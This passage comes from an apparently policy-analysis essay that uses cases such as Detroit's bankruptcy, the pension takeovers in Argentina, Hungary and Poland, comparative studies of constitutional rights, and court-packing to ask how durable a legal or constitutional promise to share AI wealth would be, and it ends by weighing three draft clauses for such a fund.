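Michigan's constitution has a very similar clause, which calls public pensions a contractual obligation and forbids cutting them. Detroit filed for bankruptcy on 18 July 2013. According to Governing, the city claimed to owe $18 billion, including an estimated $3.5 billion for pensions, but its unions disputed these figures.

American cities, but not states, can ask a federal court to reduce their debts under Chapter 9 of the bankruptcy code if their state allows it. In December 2013 Judge Steven Rhodes allowed Detroit's case to go ahead and ruled that the city could cut pensions despite Michigan's constitution. Cadwalader's *Court Rules That Detroit Is Eligible for Chapter 9* describes the ruling as the first on city pensions in bankruptcy.

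Rhodes reasoned that Michigan's constitution protected pensions only as contracts. This stopped the state and its cities from treating pensions as gifts, but the purpose of bankruptcy is to let a debtor break contracts, and federal law prevails over state constitutions. Pensions were therefore "subject to impairment in a federal bankruptcy proceeding" (quoted in Santeusanio 2014). Michigan could have given pensioners a claim on city property, or had the state guarantee their pensions, but it had done neither. Rhodes also rejected the argument that Chapter 9 violated the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers that the United States Constitution does not give to the federal government. He promised that he would "not lightly or casually" use the power to cut pensions, according to JURIST's *Detroit's Chapter 9 Bankruptcy and the Grinch Who Stole Their Pensions* (2013).

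The cuts he approved in November 2014 were smaller than the city had first proposed. Most retired city workers lost 4.5 per cent of their pension and all future cost-of-living increases. Retired police officers and firefighters kept their basic pension but lost a little over half of their yearly increases. Some city workers also had to return interest that the city said it had overpaid on their savings. The city cut the roughly $4.3 billion it owed for retirees' health care by about 90 per cent.

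Losing the annual increases costs city workers far more than the 4.5 per cent cut. The increase had been 2.25 per cent of the original pension each year, so a $20,000 pension would have grown to $29,000 after 20 years. Under the plan it drops to $19,100 and is still $19,100 after 20 years, a third less, unless the fund does well enough to restore some of the increases.

The pensioners would have lost more without outside money. An early version of the plan would have cut city workers' pensions by up to 34 per cent. Foundations, the state of Michigan and the Detroit Institute of Arts then agreed to give $816 million over 20 years, in return for protecting the museum's collection from the city's creditors. Some financial creditors got back less than 20 cents on the dollar, although their claims ranked no lower in law than the pensioners'. The pensioners did better because of public sympathy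 and a valuable art collection, which pensioners in another bankrupt city might not have. The settlement also ended the pension funds' appeal, so no higher court decided whether Rhodes was right.

A state or city's promise to share AI wealth would be exposed to federal law in the same way. Congress cannot go bankrupt, but its promise would lack another protection that Illinois employees have, because the United States Constitution's ban on laws "impairing the obligation of contracts" applies to the states and not to Congress. In 1960 the United States Supreme Court ruled in *Flemming v. Nestor* that workers have no contract-like right to their Social Security pensions. The government had stopped paying Ephram Nestor, who had contributed for 19 years, because it had deported him for his past membership of the Communist Party, and the Court allowed this. An AI dividend that Congress created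 by ordinary law would probably be just as easy to cut, whatever the law called it.

### Three governments take the accounts

In the 1990s Argentina, Hungary and Poland began to pay part of workers' compulsory pension contributions into privately managed accounts. Supporters argued that politicians would find it harder to touch savings in people's own names. The change also created a budget gap, because the state still had to pay existing pensioners while some of the money that used to pay them now went into the accounts. A government that took over the accounts would gain the savings and regain the yearly contributions, so B was unusually large.

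**Argentina** moved first, in October 2008, when President Cristina Fernández de Kirchner proposed abolishing private pension accounts weeks after Lehman Brothers collapsed. Congress did so by ordinary law within about a month. The state social security agency took over $25–30 billion belonging to about 9.5 million people, who became entitled to public pensions instead.

Fernández said she was protecting savers from the market crash. She had a case, since the private managers charged high fees and many low-paid workers would have retired with very little. But Argentina also had large debts to pay in 2009 and few willing lenders. More than half of the savings were already in government bonds, so the state now owed much of its debt to its own agency. The courts let the transfer of compulsory contributions stand, but in 2014 the Supreme Court sided with a saver who wanted his voluntary contributions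 back.

In **Hungary**, Viktor Orbán's government diverted new pension contributions to the budget late in 2010 and told about 3 million holders of private accounts to return to the state system. Anyone who wanted to keep a private account had to say so in person by the end of January 2011 and would stop earning a state pension, although their employer would go on paying for one. About 97 per cent went back. The state received roughly 3 trillion forints (about €11 billion), a tenth of the country's yearly output, and used it to reduce debt and cover current spending. It paid returning members any return their savings had earned above inflation.

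Orbán's party had two thirds of the seats in parliament, enough to amend the constitution alone. In November 2010 it used that power to stop the Constitutional Court from striking down laws on budgets, taxes and contributions for violating the right to property. The judges had just rejected a 98 per cent tax on large severance payments, and parliament brought the tax back. Account holders therefore had little hope of winning in Hungarian courts.

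The European Court of Human Rights enforces a treaty that Hungary's parliament could not amend. In *E.B. v. Hungary* in 2013, it refused to hear the complaint of a woman who had kept her private account, reasoning that her existing savings were intact and that the right to property does not guarantee a pension of any particular size. In *N.K.M. v. Hungary* the same year, it ruled for a dismissed civil servant who had lost about half of her severance pay to the revived tax. Parliament had entitled her to a definite sum, then taxed it shortly before she was due to receive it.

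**Poland** took only part of each account. On 3 February 2014 private pension funds had to hand over 51.5 per cent of their members' savings, about 153 billion zloty, to the state social insurance agency. Most of it was in government bonds, which the state then cancelled. The public pension system credited savers with an equal amount. New contributions also went to the state unless a member asked otherwise, and only about one in six did.

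Poland's constitution forbids public debt above 60 per cent of yearly output, and ordinary law required spending limits at much lower levels of debt. Cancelling the government bonds held in people's pension funds reduced the recorded debt by about 9 per cent of output, but left the government with larger pensions to pay later, which don't count as debt. The constitutional debt limit gave ministers a reason to take savings that many people thought were their own.

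President Bronisław Komorowski signed the law and then asked the Constitutional Tribunal to review it. In November 2015 the Tribunal upheld the transfer because it regarded the contributions as public money set aside for pensions, not as members' private property. It objected to some side rules, including a ban on advertising by the funds.

Neither the courts nor the voters did much to punish any of the three governments. Argentines re-elected Fernández by a wide margin in 2011, and Orbán won another two-thirds majority in 2014. Poland's governing party lost power in 2015, but the pension change was only one of many complaints against it. Most savers were years from retirement, so they lost no money they could have spent at the time, and they had a new promise from the state in place of the old account.

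### Would accounts of AI shares be safer?

These takeovers are a warning for universal basic capital, which Trammell and Ho rank as giving citizens more control than a state payment does. An account in someone's name is not automatically that person's property. Courts asked who had put the money in, whether the saver could take it out, and whether the law had fixed its purpose. By those standards, Anthropic's proposed accounts would have strengths as well as weaknesses. They would build on the federal accounts for newborns, where the government makes the first deposit and nobody can normally withdraw money before the child turns 18. A future government could argue, as Poland's did, that this is public money set aside for a public purpose.

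American law is more protective in one respect. If a court treated the accounts as private property, the government would gain little by taking them, because the Fifth Amendment would require it to compensate the owners. The government might offer a public pension as payment, as the three countries did, and a court would have to decide whether a promise that Congress can change is worth as much as the shares.

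The analogy with AI shares is weak in other ways. Argentines, Hungarians and Poles had to contribute, could not freely spend the money, and usually owned units in a fund run by one of a handful of companies. A government could take millions of accounts by sending instructions to a few managers. Much of what it took was its own debt, which it could cancel without selling anything. Freely held shares in AI companies would produce income now, and their owners would notice at once if it stopped. Governments also had an excuse that wouldn't apply to AI shares, because the accounts had been draining money from the public pension system.

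Shares that people can sell are harder for a government to take, but owners who need cash may sell them for too little. In 1992 Russia gave every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people, short of cash in a year of extreme inflation, sold theirs cheaply to traders, and a small group of buyers ended up with much of the country's industry. If AI reduced wages, people without savings might have to sell their AI shares when they most needed the income. A ban on selling would prevent that, but would make the shares look more like the compulsory accounts that courts refused to protect.

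A government can also take the income from shares without taking the shares. Suppose each citizen held $20,000 in AI shares that paid $1,000 a year. A special 60 per cent tax on those dividends would leave everyone with $400 a year and all of their shares. American courts rarely treat a tax as a taking of property, so the Fifth Amendment would probably not protect them. But the tax would be visible and would fall on every account holder at once, so it might lose a government more votes than the pension takeovers did.

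If a later legislature stopped the deposits for newborns, children born afterwards would have no account to defend, just as Illinois employees hired from 2011 on have no claim to the older, larger pensions. People who already had accounts would keep their shares and might favour the change, since it would leave more public money for them.

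## What comparisons across countries show

South Africa, Colombia and Germany have unusually active constitutional courts, and Illinois has an unusually strict pension clause, so events there may not be typical. Economists and lawyers have also compared many countries to see whether governments that write social rights into their constitutions later spend more or serve their citizens better.

### Spending after a right is adopted

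In *Rights without Resources*, Chilton and Versteeg (2017) studied the constitutions of 196 countries and found that adopting a right to education or health care brought no significant or meaningful rise in spending on either. For an earlier draft covering 186 countries, they recorded which rights each constitution contained from 1946 to 2012. By 2012, 81 per cent had a right to education and 71 per cent a right to health care. They measured public spending as a share of GDP, from 1970 for education and from 1995 for health care.

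Countries without social rights in their constitutions spend more than countries with them, but the comparison is unfair because the countries without them are typically about 68 per cent richer (Bjørnskov and Mchangama, *Do Social Rights Affect Social Outcomes?*, working paper, 2013). Denmark, which has a generous welfare state, told the United Nations that most such rights are too vague for courts to enforce.

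Chilton and Versteeg paired countries that had the constitutional right they were testing in a given year with similar countries that did not. They matched the countries on income, growth, inflation, urbanisation, the number of old people, democracy, war and the previous year's spending. Governments that readily make constitutional promises may also differ from those that don't, so Chilton and Versteeg used 87 constitutional rights to estimate how likely each country was to adopt the one they were testing.

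After matching, a right to education was associated with extra education spending of 0.031 per cent of GDP, and a right to health care with extra health spending of 0.023 per cent. Neither figure was statistically distinguishable from zero. In a country with Germany's output per person, 0.031 per cent is about €15 a head. Chilton and Versteeg treated 0.5 per cent of GDP as the smallest rise that would matter, and concluded that the true effect was smaller.

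The main test is less conclusive than it looks. Because it compares countries that spent the same amount the year before, it measures the rise in a single year. Most spending carries over from one year to the next, and the draft puts the carry-over for education at 0.934. If a right kept adding 0.031 every year, the total would eventually reach

$$\frac{0.031}{1-0.934} \approx 0.47$$

per cent of GDP, just under the threshold. The same sum for health care gives about 1.6 per cent. Both estimates are very uncertain, but they mean that a slow build-up could escape the main test. Another of Chilton and Versteeg's tests leaves out the previous year's spending and compares each country with its own trend. It puts the effect at minus 0.08 per cent of GDP for education and plus 0.16 for health care, and even the upper ends of those ranges fall below 0.5. Their finding therefore holds up, though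 with less certainty than the tiny first estimates suggest.

They found no further effect for clauses that promise free schooling or free treatment, or for rights to housing and social security. Clauses that gave people a right to education did slightly better than clauses that only set the government a goal, but the advantage disappeared under other methods.

Rosevear (2017), in *Realizing Social Rights*, found a more hopeful result for health by comparing each of 195 countries with itself from 2000 to 2015. An enforceable right to health was associated with a rise in public health spending of 0.83 per cent of GDP one year later. This is a large increase, since countries with such a right spent an average of 3.8 per cent of GDP on health in 2014. After three years the estimate was smaller and less certain. Rosevear found no convincing link between the right to education and education spending.

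The share of constitutions with an enforceable right to health rose from 32 to 43 per cent over those years, so Rosevear's result depends on roughly twenty countries. The method also does not account for countries whose health spending was already rising when they adopted the right. Chilton and Versteeg compared the five years before and after adoption and found that health spending rose slightly, but that the rise began before adoption. Lawsuits and new clinics take years, so an effect that is strongest after one year may come from a government that wanted both the clause and the spending. If so, the result is weak evidence of what a less willing successor would do.

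### Health, schooling and cash

A government could improve people's lives without spending more, so other studies looked at outcomes. Bjørnskov and Mchangama (2019) studied constitutional rights to education, health and social security in 160 countries from 1960 to 2010. They found no robust benefit from any of these rights, and some adverse medium-term effects on education, inflation and civil rights.

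In the 2013 version of Bjørnskov and Mchangama's paper, life expectancy seemed to improve over five-year periods after a country adopted a right to health, but the effect disappeared when they left out either El Salvador or Uruguay. The harm to education did not depend on any single country. The two researchers suggest that schools had less to spend on their existing pupils because they had to admit more or lost their fees.

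The main measure was the average schooling of people over 25. Nearly all of them had left school before the new right took effect, so crowded classrooms could not have shortened their education within five years. Something else probably explains the result, perhaps the upheaval that often accompanies a new constitution. So the evidence that these rights do harm is weaker than the evidence that they do little good.

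A study from the University of Connecticut found a benefit. Kaletski, Minkler and colleagues (2014), in *Does Constitutionalizing Economic and Social Rights Promote their Fulfillment?*, scored each country against the best result that any country achieves at the same income:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{X}{X_f}$$

where X is the country's result and X_f is the best result. If 76 per cent of children finish primary school and the best countries at that income manage 95 per cent, the score is 80. If AI made the country much richer, and the best countries at its new income managed 100 per cent, the score would fall to 76 unless more children finished school. The measure therefore expects more of a state as it grows richer, as the UN Covenant does with its phrase about maximum available resources.

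Kaletski and colleagues found that countries whose constitutions contained enforceable social rights scored 9.55 points higher on health, or 13 per cent above the average. Clauses that only stated a goal were not linked to higher health scores. The study left out rich countries and compared the rest at a single moment, so it could not show whether the rights came before the good results. The link between enforceable rights and the combined score for all social rights disappeared once the researchers allowed for differences between Asia, Africa and Latin America.

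The health link also disappeared when Kaletski and colleagues replaced their own classification of constitutions with one from the University of Toronto. The two teams often disagree about which rights are enforceable. Kaletski's team counts Chile's right to health care as enforceable and Albania's as a goal, while the Toronto team does the reverse. Rosevear used the Toronto classification, and Bjørnskov and Mchangama relied on it to decide which rights were enforceable. Some of the disagreement between the studies may therefore come from how researchers read the clauses.

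The finding most relevant to an AI dividend is about cash payments. Comparing fewer than 70 countries, Ben-Bassat and Dahan (2008) found in *Social rights in the constitution and in practice* that only the right to social security had a robust effect on policy. An earlier version of the paper reports that this right raised transfer payments, the money a state pays directly to people. Pensioners may notice a missing payment sooner than patients notice a worse health service, which would make a cash promise easier to defend. But Chilton and Versteeg followed countries over time and found that the right had no significant effect on social security spending.

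These studies mainly test whether a constitution contains a right, and most such clauses name no amount. The results weaken the case for a clause that promises citizens a "fair share" of AI wealth and leaves the rest to later governments. They cannot show what Brazil's spending floors or Illinois's pension formula achieved. Measures of total spending also miss changes in who benefits, such as Colombia's decision to give poorer patients the same health plan as everyone else.

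### Rights with organizations behind them

Chilton and Versteeg then asked why some constitutional rights work better than others. In *Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?* (2016), they tested six political rights and distinguished those people exercise through organizations, such as joining a union or forming a party, from those they exercise alone. The organizational rights were associated with better protection in practice. In *Our Theory on How Rights Matter in a Nutshell*, a summary of their later book, they add freedom of religion to the rights that work. Free speech, the ban on torture, and the rights to education and health care are among those that made no difference.

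A union already has members, money, and leaders who will lose their positions if the government destroys it, while a patient who cannot get treatment has to find other patients and persuade them to act. Hospitals and schools may not fight for patients and pupils, because many depend on the government for money and may lose money by serving people who cannot pay. Lawsuits can also weaken collective action. Chilton and Versteeg cite research on Argentina suggesting that people who can win treatment for themselves in court have less reason to campaign for everyone to get it.

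The evidence is about whether unions and parties can protect their own freedom, a narrower question than whether they can protect a payment. Still, it fits the contrast between Indonesia's organized teachers and the scattered people Kenya's Equalisation Fund was meant to help. Every citizen might receive an AI dividend, but defending it would not be the main purpose of any existing organization.

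In 2019, a rise in metro fares in Chile set off mass protests about inequality, and the main parties agreed to start writing a new constitution. Voters rejected the 2022 draft, which contained over 100 rights, including many social ones. Chilton, Eyzaguirre and Versteeg (2023) argue in *Social rights scapegoating* that Chileans had wrongly blamed the old constitution's limited social rights for the country's inequality. They think strong social rights are neither necessary nor sufficient for greater equality, and that Chile can still make progress without a new constitution.

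The cross-country evidence supports them on the value of adding rights. But Chilean critics also complained that the 1980 constitution left much of education, health care and pensions to private companies and gave the state a secondary role. Studies that only record which rights a constitution contains do not test that complaint.

### How long a constitution lasts

A constitutional promise can also end because the constitution itself ends. *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2009) reports that only half of all national constitutions last more than nineteen years, counting from the day they take effect until they are suspended or formally replaced. The figure depends on the method. An early draft of a related paper, *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins and colleagues, 2006), gives a median of eight years and a mean of fifteen, and a later version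 gives a mean of seventeen. Part of the gap probably comes from how the estimates treat constitutions still in force, whose final age is unknown.

If constitutions ended at a steady rate, with half gone after nineteen years, the chance that one would last t years would be

$$S(t) = 0.5^{\,t/19}$$

That gives a 23 per cent chance of lasting 40 years and about 5 per cent of lasting 80, the lifetime of a child promised a dividend at birth. Actual lifespans vary widely by region. In the 2006 draft, constitutions lasted an average of 32 years in Western Europe, 12 in Latin America and less than ten in Africa. Haiti and the Dominican Republic had each written a new one about every three years. The formula can underestimate how long a promise lasts, because a new constitution may keep it, or overestimate it, because politicians may amend the clause away while the rest of the constitution survives.

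Elkins and colleagues found in their 2007 version that wars, crises and ambitious leaders shorten constitutions' lives. Constitutions last longer when many groups take part in adopting them, when the text is specific, and when politicians can amend them fairly easily. Ginsburg and Melton give Norway's 1814 constitution as an example of easy amendment, according to The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014). Only 14 of about 900 national constitutions had reached the age of 100, and Ginsburg and Melton argue that people replace a constitution that is too rigid to adjust.

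A constitutional clause guaranteeing people a share of AI wealth gives them little protection if it is easy to amend, but if nobody can amend it, it may become a reason to replace the whole constitution. That danger is greatest if the drafters fix a percentage while AI profits are small and the sum later grows far beyond what they expected. Germany limits the danger by making only a few broad principles unamendable.

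### When the government controls the court

A government can get around its constitution by replacing the judges who enforce it. *Judicial Independence and Court-Curbing* (Versteeg, 2026) describes governments in several countries that did this, or tried to, after courts ruled against them or obstructed them. Courts can declare such measures unlawful, but the officials responsible for the measures are the ones who would have to obey the ruling.

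Hungary's Constitutional Court struck down about a third of the laws it reviewed between 1990 and 1995. From 2010, Viktor Orbán's party used its two-thirds majority to nominate judges without the opposition's agreement, add seats to the court and fill them. It also ended the rule that let any citizen challenge a law. These changes accompanied the limits on budget cases that helped Orbán take over private pension savings.

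In Poland, the Law and Justice party won a parliamentary majority in 2015 with 37 per cent of the vote. Earlier governments had appointed all fifteen judges of the Constitutional Tribunal. The new government changed how judges were appointed and refused to publish some of the Tribunal's decisions. Its support later rose as high as 47 per cent in some polls, which Versteeg attributes mostly to a booming economy and generous welfare programmes. Poles received more money from the state while the court that might have protected those payments lost its independence. A government that shares AI wealth generously could probably win support for weakening the courts in the same way, and its successor could then stop the payments.

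Other governments have openly removed or added judges. Freedom House's *Foundations of Freedom* reports that in 2021, after Nayib Bukele's party won a supermajority in El Salvador's legislature, he removed every judge of the Supreme Court's Constitutional Chamber, although the chamber had found the dismissals unconstitutional. Governments can sometimes pack a court without a supermajority. In 2016 the US states of Arizona and Georgia each added two seats to their highest courts by ordinary law, which they could do because their constitutions did not fix the number of judges.

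The test B > p × L assumed that the government has to accept whatever chance of punishment the courts create. Suppose instead that it can take control of the court at a cost C, in lost votes, protests and frightened investors, and that p then falls to almost nothing. The government now breaks its promise when

$$B > \min(p \times L,\; C)$$

In the earlier example, the government would gain 400 by keeping the AI money and lose 460 if a court caught it. If the chance of being caught, p, is 0.9, the expected loss is 414, so the government pays out the money. But if capturing the court costs only 200, the government will capture it and then keep the money. The larger the AI fund grows, the more a government can gain by controlling the judges.

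Versteeg's review of the research suggests that courts are more likely to stay independent where the public respects them, because attacking them loses votes, and where parties expect to lose power someday, because they want independent judges to protect them in opposition. In Israel, the Supreme Court has struck down some of the government's attempts to limit its power, supported by a public outcry, though the conflict continues. O'Donohue, in *How Courts Undermine Democracy*, finds that courts are easier to capture where one person or group controls the choice of judges, and recommends spreading that power more widely.

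Judges can lower C themselves by siding with the same people too often or blocking the government too many times. This is a second justification for the South African judges' reluctance to set amounts, since a court that repeatedly orders huge payments is more likely to be attacked. If an AI wealth clause let judges decide the size of the payment, it could put them in that position every year.

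## What the cases have in common, and how a clause on AI wealth might be written

Governments kept some of these sixteen promises in full, some in part, and one hardly at all.

| Promise | Who can sue | Fixed amount? | Who holds the money | Who can change the rule | What people got |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa: access to housing, health care and water | People affected | No | Government | Two thirds of the Assembly and six of nine provinces | Wider access to nevirapine, a slow emergency housing policy, no set amount of water |
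| South Africa: relief grant | People affected | R370 a month, by regulation | Government | The minister | Payments to about 8 million of the 18.3 million who may qualify |
| Colombia: health care | Any patient, free | No, but judges order specific treatments | Insurers | Congress, in two successive sessions | Court orders for most who sue, while refusals continue |
| Brazil: medicines | Any patient | No | Federal, state and local governments | Three fifths of each house, twice | Costly drugs for some claimants, on stricter terms since 2024 |
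| Brazil: shares of revenue for health and education | Prosecutors and parties, among others | Yes | Governments | Three fifths of each house, twice | Mostly the full share, though Congress has several times weakened the federal floors |
| Brazil: benefit equal to the minimum wage | Each claimant | Yes | Federal government | Three fifths of each house, twice | A benefit that has more than doubled in real value since the mid-1990s |
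| Germany: a dignified minimum | Each recipient | Parliament calculates it | Government | Nobody, for the principles; parliament, for the rate | €563 a month, unchanged since 2024 |
| Indonesia: a fifth of the budget for education | Affected citizens | Yes | Governments | A majority of the People's Consultative Assembly | The full share only from 2009, with part going to school meals in 2026 |
| Mexico: no real cuts to cash transfers | Recipients, in principle | Total budget only | Government | Two thirds of each house and most state legislatures | A growing total, but a pension worth about 1 per cent less than in 2024 |
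| Kenya: 0.5 per cent of revenue for neglected areas | Anyone | Yes | Treasury | Two thirds of each house | About 12 billion of over 40 billion shillings in ten years |
| Alaska: the oil fund's principal | Residents | Yes, all of it | State corporation | Two thirds of each house, then voters | A principal that no legislature has spent |
| Alaska: the dividend | Residents, but courts will not order payment | By statute only | State corporation, until legislators vote | Legislature, subject to the governor's veto | 26 to 86 per cent of the formula since 2016 |
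| Norway: a limit on oil-fund withdrawals | Nobody | About 3 per cent a year | State fund | Parliament, by simple majority | Withdrawals near the limit, with more in downturns |
| Illinois: public pensions | Each member | Yes | Underfunded state schemes | Three fifths of each house, then voters | Full pensions and a $143.5 billion shortfall |
| Detroit: public pensions | Each member | Yes | City schemes | Michigan's voters, though a bankruptcy judge can override the rule | A 4.5 per cent cut and no yearly increases for most city workers |
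| Argentina, Hungary and Poland: personal pension accounts | Savers, who mostly lost | The account balance | Private managers | Parliament, by ordinary law | Public pension rights in place of some or all of their savings |

A fixed amount usually helped, since it makes a breach easy to spot, but somebody still has to punish the breach. Illinois pays its pensioners by formula, and Indonesia's judges could see that 15.6 per cent fell short of the required 20. Kenya's share was just as exact, yet the Treasury kept most of it, and Alaska's legislators ignore a formula they could repeal.

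Easy access to a court helped less than one might expect. Colombians can sue more easily than almost anyone, yet insurers still refuse treatment, partly because each order usually covers one patient. In Germany and Indonesia, one case can change the law or the budget for everybody. Norway's governments have kept to their limit although nobody can sue them over it.

Money kept outside the yearly budget was generally safer. The Illinois scheme for local employees, which can collect missing contributions itself, was far better funded than the state schemes. But the governments of Argentina, Hungary and Poland took even privately managed accounts.

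Entrenchment worked best in Alaska and Illinois, where legislators cannot amend the constitution without voters' approval. Brazil's Congress can amend alone, and it has weakened the constitution's spending floors several times. But two American states are weak evidence for a general rule, and Kenya's Treasury kept the money without any amendment.

### Three clauses for a $7 trillion fund

Suppose the United States had the fund that Sanders proposes, worth $7 trillion and yielding $350 billion a year, and had amended its Constitution to give residents a claim on it. A later president, with simple majorities in both houses of Congress, wants $100 billion of the yearly income for other purposes. Spending it that way would cut the yearly payment from about $1,030 a person to about $735.

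The drafters might have written a **general right to share**:

> Everyone has the right to a fair share of the wealth that artificial intelligence creates. The state must take reasonable measures, within its available resources, to fulfil this right.

The easiest way for the government to avoid the clause is to pay $250 billion and call that fair. It could also keep spending $350 billion but count existing hospital budgets as part of the share. Only a court could stop it, and the wording leaves unclear whether a court could. The OECD's *Economic, social, cultural and new rights*, a guide for people drafting constitutions, distinguishes rights on which judges have the last word, rights on which legislators can overrule them, and aspirations that only voters enforce. Judges would have to decide which of these the clause created. If they followed South African judges, they would probably strike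 down a payment that left out people without smartphones, but hesitate to rule that $735 was too little.

A sudden cut might still look like retrogression, so a government willing to wait would freeze the payment instead. If prices rose by 3 per cent a year, a frozen payment of $350 billion would lose $100 billion of its real value in about eleven years.

A **protected principal**, on Alaska's model, would secure the shares but leave the dividend to statute:

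> No one may spend the principal of the AI Fund. Congress shall decide by law how to use the fund's income.

Congress could then take the $100 billion with an ordinary appropriation. No court would have grounds to object, so voters would be the only obstacle. Congress would also have respectable precedents, since Texas and New Mexico use their sovereign wealth funds mainly for education (Fortune, 2026). If Congress paid the same fraction of the intended dividend as Alaska did in 2025, residents would get about $270 each.

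A ban on spending the principal would not fully protect it, because the fund's managers could still sell AI shares and buy government bonds. The Treasury would then have the cash, in exchange for a promise to repay the fund. Argentina's pension savings were similarly already largely in government debt when the state took them. The clause would therefore also need to ban the fund from lending to the government.

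An **automatic dividend** would remove the yearly vote:

> Every October the trustees shall pay each resident an equal share of 5 per cent of the fund's average market value over the past five years. The payment requires no appropriation. Any resident may sue for an unpaid sum plus interest.

Here the government can't just withhold the money, because a court could calculate the missing amount and order the trustees to pay all residents. Its easiest option is to let the payment go ahead and then take some of it back. A special tax of 28.6 per cent on the dividend would raise $100 billion. If the drafters had banned special taxes, Congress could reduce other benefits instead. Social Security has about 70 million recipients, and cutting each one's pension by the amount of the dividend would save about $72 billion.

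Drafters could also forbid any law that reduces a benefit because someone receives the dividend, but Congress can cut a benefit without giving its reason. No clause about one payment can guarantee that people end up better off once the rest of the budget adjusts. Still, a pension cut or a tax requires an open vote that millions of people would notice, whereas the government could use the other two clauses to reduce the payment during routine budget talks.

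The automatic dividend would also have rich opponents. Norway and Alaska built their funds from resources they already owned or controlled, as Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*. The AI fund would take its shares at the expense of private owners. If Congress later cancelled those shares, the remaining shareholders would gain about $7 trillion. They would lobby against the protected principal too, so both clauses need to forbid giving the shares away as well as spending them.

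### Who counts as an AI company

All three clauses depend on someone deciding what counts as AI, and a hostile government could change that decision. Indonesia's government counted school meals as education, and an American government could similarly classify an AI company as some other kind of company.

The U.S. Senate bill would require the Treasury secretary to adjust its threshold of computing operations every year as training methods change. The threshold should fall as training becomes more efficient, because companies can build equally capable models with fewer operations. A secretary who kept or raised the threshold instead would exempt companies without asking Congress, though the bill's other tests, such as running AI data centres, would still catch some of them.

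If a company were relabelled to fall outside the definition, the fund would keep the shares it already had, but the company would no longer owe the Treasury matching shares when it issued new stock. If a company with 200 million shares, half of them in the fund, gave another 80 million to insiders, the fund's stake would drop from 50 per cent to about 36. If every company did this, the fund would lose $2 trillion of its value and the yearly payout would fall by $100 billion. The money would go to the insiders, though a government that had allowed it could expect favours in return.

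The Senate bill closes some of these gaps. It counts companies under common control as one, so a large company could not split itself into pieces that each earn less than $200 million. It still treats many companies that move abroad by merger as American. Large buyers of AI services would also have to report their suppliers to the tax authorities, which would make hidden sales easier to find.

A harder problem is that the profits may go to companies that use AI instead of those that sell it. A drug maker that designs medicines with a rented model is not an AI company under the bill, and neither is a factory that buys robots. If competition made models cheap, most of the gains could go to such firms and their customers, and the fund would own half of a fairly small industry. A fund that held shares in all large companies would avoid the problem because it wouldn't need a definition of AI.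 But it would give companies with little connection to AI a reason to fight the clause.

### A formula for an unknown sum

Nobody knows how much AI companies will earn. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want a government stake partly as insurance as they struggle to become profitable. A formula that suits a fund of $7 trillion may work badly at a tenth or ten times that size.

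Averaging the fund's value over five years, as Alaska does, smooths ordinary ups and downs but not extreme ones. Suppose the fund is worth $7 trillion for four years and then loses 90 per cent of its value. The five-year average is still $5.74 trillion, so the trustees would have to pay out 5 per cent of that, or $287 billion, from a fund worth $700 billion. To do so they would have to sell about 41 per cent of the shares at the low price. If the fund had instead doubled every year to reach $7 trillion, the average would be about $2.7 trillion, and residents would receive 1.9 per cent of the fund's current value instead of 5 per cent.

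A cap of 8 per cent of the current value would prevent the forced sale, but the payment after the crash would be only about $165 a person. A guaranteed minimum of $1,000 would protect people from that, but it would cost $340 billion a year, most of which would have to come from taxes. The government would then have a much stronger motive to escape the clause, because it would be paying out money it had other uses for.

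Too much money causes a different problem. At $70 trillion the automatic dividend would be about $10,300 a person, or $3.5 trillion a year, whatever hospitals or schools needed. The drafters could give the public budget a share of large payouts. If P is the payout per person and m is a threshold, the dividend d could be

$$d = \min(P, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\max(0, P - m)$$

With m at $2,000, residents would get the whole payout today. At $70 trillion they would get about $6,150 each, and the government would get about $1.4 trillion for public services. This lowers B in the test B > p × L, because a government that already receives 40 per cent of the money lawfully has less to gain from breaking the law to get the rest. The threshold m would need to rise with prices, or inflation would slowly move money from residents to the government.

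### Should one generation bind the next?

If the government wants the $100 billion, its voters may sincerely believe that hospitals need the money more, and it is not obvious why an earlier majority should overrule them.

Thomas Jefferson thought a constitution should not bind later generations. In 1789, in *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, he argued that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that each generation may use it but may not restrict how later ones do. He worked out from French mortality tables that half the adults alive at any moment would be dead within about 19 years, and concluded that after that a constitution rules by force and not by right. The same calculation today would probably give more than thirty years. He also rejected the reply that later generations can always repeal a law they dislike, because factions, bribery and unequal representation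 get in the way. This objection applies strongly to an American amendment, since thirteen states can block a repeal and the thirteen smallest have less than 5 per cent of the population.

*James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, written in February 1790, replied that the living have a natural title only to the earth in its natural state, and that they take on obligations when they benefit from improvements made by the dead. Madison thought the burdens passed on should not exceed the benefits. By that standard, an AI fund is easier to defend than an Illinois pension, because people born later would inherit $7 trillion along with a rule about the money, whereas Illinois taxpayers inherited mostly debt. Madison also feared that laws which lapsed every 19 years would set off violent struggles over property, which seems likely if ownership of half of the AI industry were open to dispute on a known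 date.

In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron makes a more modern case against binding. He objects that when citizens disagree about rights, strong courts let a few unelected judges decide for them by majority vote. He assumes working democratic institutions and citizens who mostly take rights seriously, so his argument is weaker in a country like Hungary, where the governing party took control of the court.

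*Constitutional Precommitment Revisited* (Kis, 2009) explains that Waldron also criticizes the comparison with Ulysses. Ulysses was out of his mind at the mast, but a later majority that wants hospitals instead of dividends simply disagrees with an earlier one. Ulysses also gave his crew exact orders, whereas a constitution gives judges abstract principles to interpret.

Of the draft clauses, the automatic dividend overrides later voters most firmly, but it is exact, like Ulysses's orders, so judges only have to do a calculation. The general right to share leaves later voters more freedom, but only by letting judges decide what is fair.

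Defenders of entrenchment reply that some fixed rules make self-government possible. Spinoza, whom Elster quotes, pointed to the Persians, who worshipped their kings as gods but did not let them repeal established laws. The political theorist Stephen Holmes gives a more democratic reason in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (1988), which asks how a constitutional convention can pre-empt the consent of later citizens. Kis summarizes his answer: a crowd of individuals cannot decide anything together until it has settled how to decide, and it cannot settle this if the procedure is always open to challenge.

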